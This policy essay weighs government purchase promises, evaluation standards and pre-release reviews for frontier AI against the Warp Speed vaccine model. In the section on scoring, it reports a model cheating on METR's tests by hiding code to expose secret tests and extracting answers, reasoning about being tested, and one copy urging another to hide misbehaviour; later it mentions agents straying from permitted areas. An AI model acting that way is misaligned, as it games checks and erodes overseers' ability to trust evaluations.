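### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

Britain has tried an advance market commitment in AI. In November 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, promised £100 million for inference chips, which run trained AI models. According to the news report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, she modelled the promise on how the government had bought Covid vaccines, and offered guaranteed payments to British start-ups whose chips met set performance standards. She admitted the sum "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the United States and China.

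The terms had changed by June 2026, when ministers published a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* promises £150 million for new inference chips and another £250 million for more specialized chips as they mature. Both sums come out of £750 million for a national AI supercomputer. To qualify, a company's chips must outperform the best hardware available. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* points out that the plan also no longer limits the money to British companies. Ministers say only that British firms are "well placed to compete".

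Progress has been slow. At the end of July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would award the £150 million that summer and have the first chips running in early 2028 (*Expression of Interest*, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a winner by early December. Pfizer, by comparison, had its contract about ten weeks after Warp Speed began. A start-up that needed the British promise before it could invest would have been waiting for more than a year.

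The government also changed in between. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) is now labelled as published under Keir Starmer's government, which ended in 2026. The new ministers have kept investing in AI hardware, but a company can't use an announcement to secure a loan. The vaccine donors' promise was easier to rely on because the World Bank backed it.

The start-ups have raised far more from investors than the government has offered to spend. By June, Fractile and Olix, the two that ministers mention most often, had together raised more than £320 million. That includes $220 million Olix raised earlier in the year, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. In November, Fractile raised over £500 million more at a valuation above £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Even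 if Fractile won the whole £150 million, it would receive less than a third of what it raised in November.

The £150 million probably didn't decide whether Fractile or Olix would build their chips, so it probably fails the test that a promise matters only when a project wouldn't go ahead without it. It might still have helped. The state bought shares in those rounds through its own funds, and private investors may have been more willing to join a company whose government was planning to buy. The winners will also run their chips for many different researchers, which would give them something to show larger customers. A well-known first customer may be worth more to a new chip company than the payment. Nobody can separate these effects from the general enthusiasm for AI chips in 2026.

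The plan leans the opposite way from the mixture that Ahuja and colleagues recommended. It sets aside £120 million to help companies design and test new chips, which is push funding, and £400 million to buy chips. About three-quarters of the money therefore depends on success. If the five-company calculation is a good guide, the plan gives a lot to companies close to a finished chip and little to one with an unusual design and a 10% chance of success.

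Britain has a separate £180 million scheme in which the government acts as an early customer for small AI companies. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that the first two contracts, in December 2026, were worth £3.1 million and £2 million. Arondite will use the larger one, a significant sum for a company with 80 staff, to help the Ministry of Defence switch between AI models from different suppliers. Doubleword will use the other to try to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* says the companies keep the intellectual property. These contracts pay for development work, so they are closer to push funding than to a promise to buy, although the government may well become a customer for the result.

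None of this is likely to make frontier models arrive much sooner. Cheaper inference chips would let AI companies serve customers with less hardware and leave more for training, but the British ones won't be running in the national supercomputer until 2028, and then only in small numbers. The ministers' stated goal is a share of the world chip market, and a promise to buy makes more sense for that than for speeding up AI.

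### Rare earths, Pentagon contracts and a reserve of computing power

The United States has made a bigger promise in another industry. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for two metals used in powerful magnets. At the market price then, around $60, the government would owe about $50 on each kilogram. If the price rises above $110, the government eventually takes 30% of the excess. It also bought $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed buyers for everything a new magnet factory produces.

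The price floor makes sense because Chinese producers dominate the market and can sell cheaply enough to make a new American mine unprofitable. Without it, investors might refuse to fund the mine even if they believed it would work and customers wanted the metal, because a fall in price could wipe out their investment.

No equivalent fear is holding back the leading AI companies at present. Schneier and Sanders worry about free Chinese models, but Anthropic's revenue has kept growing in spite of them. If that changed, a price guarantee might start to matter, though it would be much harder to write for AI than for a metal, which will be the same product in 2035 as it was in 2025.

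The government's purchases of AI itself have been too small to influence these companies much. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For Anthropic, $200 million was about a month's sales at the time. At October 2026 run rates, it was less than a day's sales for Anthropic and about a day and a half's for OpenAI, using the lower estimate of OpenAI's revenue.

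The companies haven't treated the government as an important source of money either. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Both wanted good relations with Washington, and they presumably hoped that officials would get used to their products and that they could charge more later. Companies will give up some revenue to be government suppliers, so officials may be able to get conditions into contracts without paying much. But threatening to withhold such a small payment won't make a company work faster.

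In the November 2025 post in which he said OpenAI didn't want guarantees for its data centres, Altman suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, or buy a large amount of computing power and decide how to use it. He thought a national reserve of computing power made a lot of sense, and said it should benefit the government rather than private companies.

If the government bought computing power that already existed, frontier AI would probably slow down a little, because AI companies couldn't have the chips in the reserve. Officials could then lend the chips to people whose work they wanted to speed up, such as safety researchers and scientists. This would steer AI more directly than trying to influence what companies do with their own chips.

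A promise to buy computing power several years from now could do more. Chip and memory makers have to start building factories years before they open, and they can't be sure that the AI boom will last. A factory that costs $20 billion and opens in 2030 needs customers well into the 2030s. The same kind of doubt held back vaccine makers. A binding government order for the early 2030s could persuade a manufacturer to build a factory it would otherwise have postponed, and AI companies would benefit from the extra supply even if they never sold the government anything.

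The order would have to be very large and long-lasting, and the extra chips would come too late for people who expect AGI before 2030. Still, such an order is probably the best use of a promise to buy if the aim is faster AI.

### How large a promise would have to be

An order worth 10% of a company's sales would be hard to ignore. For Anthropic and OpenAI together, such orders would now total about $13 billion a year, so every eighteen months the government would spend more than the budget usually cited for Warp Speed. Even then the effect might not last, because Anthropic's revenue run rate grew by more than its share of that total in October 2026 alone.

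The incentive would also be smaller than the order, because the companies have no spare computing power and could serve the government only by turning other customers away. If the government pays 10% more than the customers it displaces, a $10 billion order replaces about $9.1 billion of other sales, so the company gains only about $0.9 billion. If the government pays the same price, the company gains only a more reliable customer.

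Steering AI development is cheaper than speeding it up, because the government only has to cover the extra cost of doing things its way. Suppose a company is going to train a model anyway, and protecting it from foreign spies would cost another $2 billion. Other customers would pay an extra $0.5 billion for the protection, leaving the company $1.5 billion short. If it makes 20 cents of additional profit on each dollar of government business, an order of $7.5 billion would cover the gap. That order makes sense if the government needs that much AI, but otherwise a $1.5 billion grant would be a much better deal.

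Orders of a few billion dollars could therefore influence how a leading company protects its models, or lead it to build a version that government agencies can use on their own secure computers. They are unlikely to affect how soon it trains its next model. They are also too small to pay for the strictest security, for which the Institute for Progress's plan for government-owned data centres makes more sense.

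Purchase promises are better aimed at smaller companies and neglected products. A promise of $1 billion was enough for the hypothetical safety tool, and the government would probably not have to pay it. But officials must be able to describe and test the tool in advance. For more basic research, Kraprayoon would use quick grants instead. D'Souza and colleagues' arithmetic supports this approach, since a $0.5 billion project with a 2% chance of success would need a $25 billion reward, which few investors would believe a government would ever pay.

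Promises would matter much more to the leading companies if demand from their customers fell. If customers would pay only $15 billion for the same $10 billion model, instead of $40 billion, the company would cancel the training run because it needs $20 billion. The $5 billion promise that made no difference before would then be exactly enough for the run to go ahead.

The government could structure such a promise like its rare-earth guarantee, agreeing to pay the difference whenever sales of a successful model fell below $20 billion. While customers were paying $40 billion, it would owe nothing. But the company would have less reason to find customers, because the government would replace every dollar of sales it lost below $20 billion. The Pentagon's guarantee to MP Materials avoids most of this problem because it is tied to the metal's market price, which the company has little control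 over. Frontier models have no comparable market price to tie a guarantee to.

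## Whether success in frontier AI can be defined in advance

Rewarding a company for a better model is as awkward as guaranteeing its price, because the contract has to say what counts as better.

Operation Warp Speed could largely define success in advance. Scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so every company was targeting the same known virus. The programme wanted 300 million doses, which anyone could count, and GAO reported to Congress in February 2021 that it had not yet received them. The United States also had an agency, the FDA, that routinely decided whether vaccines worked.

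### What the vaccine makers had to prove

The FDA published its standard in *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) on 30 June 2020, six weeks after the programme's launch. It told companies to compare their vaccine with a placebo, without letting volunteers or their doctors know who had received which. The vaccine had to prevent at least 50% of cases, and the lower end of the confidence interval around that estimate had to be above 30%.

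The second condition keeps a vaccine from passing when its trial has too few cases. Suppose 20 people fall ill in the placebo group and 10 in an equally large vaccine group. The estimated efficacy is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7% to 77%, so the vaccine might have no effect. With 200 cases in the placebo group and 100 in the vaccine group, the estimate is still 50%, but the interval is 36% to 61% and the vaccine passes.

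The agency also defined a case as a positive laboratory test and at least one of eleven symptoms, such as a cough or a fever.

Choosing a specific number was unusual, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a trade report. *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (Fink, 2020) gives the FDA's reasons for wanting a demanding one. A weak vaccine could make people careless and get in the way of better vaccines. And the more vaccines there were in trials, the greater the chance that a weak one would pass by luck. If six useless vaccines each had a one in forty chance of passing a lax test, the chance that at least one would pass would be about one in seven.

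The FDA's outside advisers still argued about the standard. *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions as first readouts loom* (Mezher, 2020) reports that one adviser thought the agency's measures leaned towards mild illness and that most of them were subjective. Another wanted the trials to count infections, because preventing them would do most to stop the virus spreading. Philip Krause of the FDA replied that trials of severe disease might have to be almost ten times as big, and that "we would never get a vaccine". The World Health Organization's preferred target was 70%, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sets Bar for COVID-19 Vaccine Approval at 50% Effectiveness*.

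The vaccine target was a compromise, and the FDA chose it partly because a trial could reach it in time. But the argument over it was narrow, because everyone wanted to prevent the same disease and every alternative meant counting sick or infected people in two groups. The results made the argument matter less, because the first five of the programme's vaccines to report results all beat 50% easily. According to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*, the agency later dropped the number and asked companies to justify their own.

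The buyers did not have to settle any of this. Pfizer's contract made payment depend on FDA clearance and delivery, which left the medical questions to the agency. The guidance wasn't binding, so the FDA could use its judgement. Fink told the advisers, for example, that a very effective vaccine might need fewer severe cases in the placebo group than the agency had recommended. Officials can give an evaluator that much discretion only if both sides trust it. The FDA had just published stricter standards for emergency use despite a dispute with the White House over them.

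### Three rules for technological fixes

In December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University published "Three rules for technological fixes" in *Nature*. They asked why research had done so much to prevent disease and so little to teach children to read. According to Yaqub (2015), Nelson had worked for decades on the broader question of why Americans could put a man on the moon but not improve life in the ghetto.

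**The technology must contain most of the solution**, as a vaccine does. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains that vaccines work reliably even in a health system that two experts called "notoriously dysfunctional", whereas no method of teaching reading has come to dominate. That reliability applies to individual patients, but a country still needs clinics to give the vaccine. In January 2021, most of the United States' doses had not yet been given.

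Whether success in frontier AI can be defined in advance depends on what the government wants from it. If the government wants to find flaws in a piece of software, a model can do most of that work. Faster economic growth also requires companies to reorganize their work around the model, retrain people and sometimes get the law changed.

**People must be able to judge the effects by criteria that few dispute.** Sarewitz and Nelson thought such criteria allowed doctors, schools, insurers and manufacturers to work towards vaccination without anyone forcing them to agree. General-purpose AI meets this condition poorly, because people who use the same model for different work disagree about how good it is.

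**Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.** Vaccines have had one for more than two hundred years. Frontier AI fits this rule well, since the leading companies all train broadly similar large neural networks and improve them from one model to the next. It fits less well if Laye is right that half the answer lies in new kinds of research.

Sarewitz said that when a problem doesn't satisfy the rules, nobody should expect or advertise that research will solve it in the short or medium term. The very rapid improvement in AI models doesn't contradict him, because the rules are about solving social problems, and a much better model may not help with that.

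A better reason to be careful with the rules is that they would have steered research away from solar power. According to Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and concluded that research should put removing carbon dioxide from the air ahead of low-carbon energy. Since then solar panels have become about 90% cheaper and have spread around the world, while air capture is still tiny and depends on promises like those of the carbon-removal buyers. Governments subsidized solar power heavily, so research was not the only cause of its growth. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz recast the rules as a way to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing between them, which seems about the right amount of weight to give them.

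### Crash programmes with clear and unclear goals

The history of crash programmes seems to support the second rule.

| Programme | Aim | How anyone could tell | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | An atomic bomb | An explosion | First test in July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1961 | A person on the moon and safely back by the end of the decade | The astronauts came home | Done in July 1969 |
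| War on cancer, 1971 | The conquest of cancer | No agreed test | The death rate rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 | Machine intelligence for the armed forces | Demonstrations of single projects | Some useful parts, no general machine intelligence |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine | FDA clearance and a count | First doses on time, the full number around the end of April 2021 |

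The programmes with clear goals did better, but that doesn't show that they did better because their goals were clear. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and rockets had been putting satellites into orbit since 1957. Before he announced the moon landing, President Kennedy asked his vice president which space project the United States could win. He picked a clear goal because the engineering was advanced enough to allow one. President Nixon couldn't have set a date for curing cancer with the same confidence, because nobody knew what a cure would involve.

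HIV is the most useful counterexample, because it shows that a clear target doesn't help much if the science behind it isn't ready. An HIV vaccine trial counts infections in two groups, much as a Covid trial does, so success is just as easy to recognize. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but there is still no licensed one.

The Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years, complicates the comparison further. One of its projects was a driverless military vehicle that had to cover set distances at set speeds. Although that goal was clear enough, DARPA had wound the project down by the end of the 1980s.

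DARPA's research on speech recognition is better evidence that measurement can help. In the late 1980s its teams began working on shared sets of recordings, a government laboratory scored the results, and error rates fell for years. Faster computers accounted for some of the improvement, but the shared test at least let a funder see which methods were working.

A purchase contract also needs much more than a clear aim, which is one reason D'Souza and colleagues thought pull funding wouldn't have worked for the Manhattan Project or Apollo. When Kennedy announced his goal in May 1961, NASA hadn't decided how to get to the moon. It didn't choose to use a separate small lander until July 1962, so a specification from 1961 might well have described the wrong spacecraft. The Manhattan Project ended up with two quite different bombs. The government coped because it was mostly paying its contractors'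 costs as they arose and could change the design.

AI companies don't need an agreed definition of success. They have improved their models for years without one, because customers decide whether each new model is worth paying for. The lack of a definition is a much bigger problem for a government that wants to pay for success than for one that pays part of the costs.

### Putting AGI in a contract

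The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think AGI is a poor target. Their spring 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts it with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed the world at once. They think no particular level of ability marks AGI's arrival, and they expect its economic effects to take decades to spread.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the many definitions of AGI into three groups and find a fault in each. The first group defines AGI by its effects, as OpenAI did in 2018 with "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kapoor and Narayanan object that this describes the state of the world rather than a piece of software. However clever an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless people let it run experiments on patients. The second group defines AGI by whether the system really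 understands and reasons as people do, which is hard to observe. The third relies on test scores, which companies can raise without making a model much more useful.

Their claim about decades is open to dispute, and the AI companies' sales have grown very fast since they made it. A buyer who rejects it could still have trouble with the rest of the argument, because a buyer needs something to measure before paying.

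Some researchers think AGI is measurable. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use the framework from "A Definition of AGI", a paper Khoja co-wrote, to argue that AI is already about halfway there. But it is harder to write a definition that a paying government, five companies and a court would all accept, and that still describes what the government wanted. The old "coffee test", described in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, requires a machine to go into a stranger's house and make coffee. Anyone could judge the result, but a company could presumably win the money with a good kitchen robot rather than AGI.

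Microsoft and OpenAI tried to define AGI in a contract, with far more at stake than most government buyers would have. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were supposed to end when OpenAI achieved AGI, as defined in 2019 by OpenAI's charter. By 2023, according to press reports that Willison cites, the two companies had privately agreed that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors.

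Accountants could apply that test, though they might disagree about the result. But it measures business success, which has little to do with how good the AI is. OpenAI's models improved during 2026 while the company was still losing money. A government that used the test would also pay only companies that were already rich.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft, so OpenAI would have had a reason to declare early and Microsoft a reason to object. The announcement did not name the experts or say what test they would use. The companies also set a fallback date, with Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods ending in 2030 if the panel hadn't verified AGI by then.

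The panel's job lasted about six months. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published in April, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, as does Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm.

The companies said they wanted certainty, and they got it by replacing a technical event with a date and a cap. They didn't say they made the change because AGI was impossible to define, and they had other reasons to renegotiate, since the same deal let OpenAI sell all its products through other cloud providers. A government could also use a date and a cap, but a payment made in 2030 regardless of results wouldn't reward success.

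### When the payment depends on the scoring

There is no agreed test for AGI, so a contract would probably use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score, and some contain errors from the start. MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions from 2020, was for years one of the standard measures of a language model. By 2024 the best models were scoring around 90%, and a team that rechecked 5,700 of the questions estimated that about 6.5% had something wrong with them. If all of those faults were wrong answers in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5%, and a contract that required 95% would pay only for a model that reproduced some of the key's errors.

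Measuring the length of tasks a model can complete looks more promising, because the measure has no maximum score. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls this the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks.

In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

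If a government had promised $5 billion for the first model with a time horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week, whether OpenAI got the money would have depended on how the scorers treated the cheating.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range | Paid at 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
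| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

The FDA's rule about the bottom of the range would help a little. The agency's 30% floor was three-fifths of its 50% target, so the equivalent floor for a 40-hour target would be 24 hours. The 71-hour estimate would fail, because its range starts at 13 hours. But a range of 13 to 11,400 hours mostly reflects a lack of evidence, since excluding the cheating left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. Wide ranges are normal for this measure. METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

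New tests would cost very little compared with the reward. Having three skilled people each attempt fifty new 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. The organizers would have to keep the tasks secret, though, and replace them once models could do them all.

A contract could also adopt METR's usual rule and treat cheating as failure. OpenAI would then have missed the $5 billion by a wide margin. But METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the surrounding instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and a company denied $5 billion would raise that in court. The scorers would also have to catch the cheating, and a big reward gives companies less reason to look for it themselves.

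Volunteers in a vaccine trial don't know which injection they got, so they can't behave differently because of it. This protection is hard to copy in AI testing because a model can often work out that it is being tested. METR saw the model reason a good deal about the test itself, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which one copy of the model had tried to get another to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, and said it could worry more if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to hide it. So a clean test result alone would not show a buyer that a model is well behaved.

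METR also lacks the FDA's authority. It tested the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. The FDA can demand a company's data, inspect its factories and keep its product off the market. An AI contract worth billions of dollars would need an evaluator with some of the same powers.

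### Narrower targets that a buyer can check

Advocates of paying for success can reply that nobody has to buy AGI. Some narrower results are easier to check than a vaccine.

Mathematical proof is the best example of success that can be defined in advance. Programs called proof assistants can check every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls. After years of work, twelve referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof in a form a computer could check, finishing in 2014. A government that promised money for a machine-checked proof would need no panel to judge it, and the proof would be valid even if the AI had behaved badly while producing it. The government would still have to state the theorem correctly,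 because leaving out one condition can make a hard problem trivial.

Most theorems have little practical value, and AI companies already compete to prove the famous ones, so a prize would often pay for work that was going to happen anyway. Proofs about software are more useful. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification said. The proof took roughly twenty person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which explains why so little software has one. If AI greatly reduces that labor, a government could offer a fixed sum for a proven version of, say, the software that controls water pumps. The proof wouldn't cover faulty hardware or a bad specification, but it would rule out whole classes of attack.

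A buyer can also use the FDA's method for ordinary office work. Suppose a health department wants an AI to spot dangerous drug combinations in patients' records. It could ask doctors to mark 1,000 fresh records and require an error rate of no more than 2%, with the upper end of the confidence interval below 3%. A model that made 20 errors would just pass. The department could keep the records secret until the day of the test, so the company couldn't prepare for them, and use new ones every year. Such a purchase would reward a company for fitting existing models to a job, but it would do very little to speed up the next frontier model.

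Security is harder to test, but it is probably the most valuable of these targets, since the market pays for too little of it. The Institute for Progress's plan for protecting model weights already calls for government hackers to attack the data centres every quarter. To tie a payment to the results, officials could put a decoy file in the building and give the hackers a fixed budget and six months to steal it.

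A failed attack would show only that those hackers failed, and a foreign government might spend more or be more patient. The FDA faced similar uncertainty about the vaccines, so it had the trials continue after it authorized them. A security contract could similarly pay a third of the money after the first failed attack and the rest over several years, as long as new teams of hackers kept failing.

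## What government approval and coordination could speed up in AI

The FDA decided both whether a vaccine worked and when people could have it, so each day it saved in reviewing Pfizer's application would have brought the first shots a day sooner.

No American agency has that role for AI. A company that finishes a general-purpose model can start selling it the same day without a licence. But a company selling software that diagnoses disease generally needs the FDA's permission, and a drug designed by AI needs the same trials as any other. Faster approval would get those products to people sooner, but it would hardly speed up the next frontier model.

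Before 2026, there was no general approval process for a Warp Speed programme to shorten. That year the government created something like one, and the leading companies started waiting for officials whom the law doesn't require them to consult.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after calling off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation. The White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order applies to "covered frontier models", meaning those with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models count.

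A company can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The final order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

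The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to roughly 50 organizations in April and was expanding access to 200 on the day Trump signed. For a model released like this, a government review might delay the first partners' access without delaying the public release.

Some testing was already happening. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let CAISI, the federal testing centre, examine their models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements.

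Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, companies don't have to say whether they took part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

The secrecy means AI companies have no public standard like the one the FDA gave vaccine makers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will need a review. She points out that export rules have long made this possible for other technologies. For encryption, the government published the strength that triggered controls but kept its assessment methods secret.

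A published threshold for AI would be harder to choose. Past proposals used the amount of computing in a training run, often 10²⁶ operations, which a company knows in advance. But a company can stay below the threshold and still make its model much more capable through later training that uses less computing. De Mooy would use a simple threshold to decide which models get a closer look, then test what those models can do.

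Semafor's *View* is less worried about the secrecy, arguing that officials have little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. It says the main value of early access is a head start on new hacking abilities. If that is right, the framework is partly a way for the government to get new models early, and the government has less reason to finish quickly than a regulator with applicants waiting.

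### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

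In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reason and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases through a fair, clear process based on technical facts.

The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several older models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards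 extraordinarily strong, but the government hasn't published its own account.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. The government let more than 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

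OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 partners got access on 26 June, and everyone else got it on 9 July, after CAISI had tested the model further. OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions.

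Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted". That is the legal position, but OpenAI had waited anyway, and it wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default".

### When a review saves time

Supporters of early testing can argue that it prevents a worse interruption later. Suppose a review adds *d* days to a launch and reduces the chance of a suspension lasting *s* days by *q*. On average it saves time only if:

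q × s > d

A review that adds the full 30 days can't save time by preventing an 18-day suspension. One that adds 13 days, as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 did, would have to reduce the chance of a suspension by 72 percentage points (13 ÷ 18) to break even. If officials test the model while the company is doing its own tests, the review might add only three days, and a reduction of 17 points would be enough.

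A day's suspension is worse than a day's delay, though, because customers have already built the model into their work. If it is twice as bad, the 13-day review needs to lower the chance of a suspension by only 36 percentage points to be worthwhile. A serious attack using a new model could also lead to a much longer ban. Lowering the chance of a six-month ban by about seven points would be enough to justify 13 days of review.

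The weak part of this argument is *q*. Fable 5 went through weeks of testing before launch, some of it with the US government, but the Commerce Department still restricted it three days after launch. More testing might not have helped, because part of the problem was that one arm of the government acted on a report it received after launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have learned from this. He wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

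Warp Speed's vaccine teams were meant to provide that kind of coordination. An AI company would benefit from one office that collects and settles the government's objections before launch. De Mooy also wants a fixed deadline, after which the company can release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Companies would then know the longest they would normally have to wait.

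Release delays also don't necessarily slow research. A company can usually keep using an unreleased model to help build the next one, and it may have more chips for research while it serves fewer customers. It loses revenue that would pay for later chips, but losing two or three weeks' sales of one model won't change Anthropic's plans much. The Fable 5 directive was more disruptive than an ordinary delay because it also covered foreign staff, some of whom presumably work on new models.

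### The Accord and outside auditors

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

An outside audit need not delay a model's release. An auditor who can watch the training and read safety test results as they come in could have most of a report ready on the day the company finishes the model. The FDA similarly reviewed vaccine data in stages. Starting the audit only after the model is complete would add weeks, and so would a shortage of qualified auditors. Since the Accord has no legal force, a company could release a model over its auditor's objections.

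Auditors could save more time during training than at release, because a careful outsider might have caught the security failures behind the summer's pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 October the NSA and two other federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing such failures. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the advice, which includes:

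- letting AI agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway;
- planting decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area;
- bringing in outside auditors to check the controls;
- restarting training only once senior managers accept the risk.

The first of these is meant to prevent the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents. Setting up such controls might take days or weeks, but a company that skips them risks losing a month.

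Mandatory incident reporting would add little delay because it mostly takes staff time. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is considering it, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One reason is that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August.

### Warp Speed's features in frontier AI

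The table matches the main features of Warp Speed to their closest equivalents in frontier AI as of late 2026. The last column covers both speed and safety.

| Warp Speed feature | Does frontier AI have it? | Who supplies it | What the state could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development money | Yes, in far larger sums | Investors, lenders and customers | Money for security, safety and neglected research |
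| Promises to buy | Mostly, because demand exceeds supply | Businesses and consumers | Long-term orders for computing power in the 2030s |
| Building before results are in | Yes | AI companies, cloud companies and chip suppliers | A standby guarantee in case lenders withdraw |
| Several technologies at once | Partly, since rivals train similar kinds of model | Competing companies | Grants for unusual designs |
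| Priority for scarce supplies | No general priority | Chipmakers and cloud companies choose their customers | Priority orders, which move chips without making more |
| Quick permits and construction help | Partly | Federal agencies, states and utilities | Faster grid connections |
| A published standard for success | No | Customers judge for themselves; the NSA's test is secret | Public thresholds for review |
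| Early review by a regulator | Partly, by voluntary agreement | CAISI and the NSA | More testers, a deadline and release by default |
| Officials working alongside companies | Only during some tests | CAISI staff and company engineers | Security specialists placed inside the companies |
| Leaders who could act across agencies | No | The Super Intelligence Force advises the president | Power to settle disputes between agencies |
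| Government distribution | Not needed for paying customers | Cloud companies and the AI companies | Access for hospitals, small utilities and researchers |

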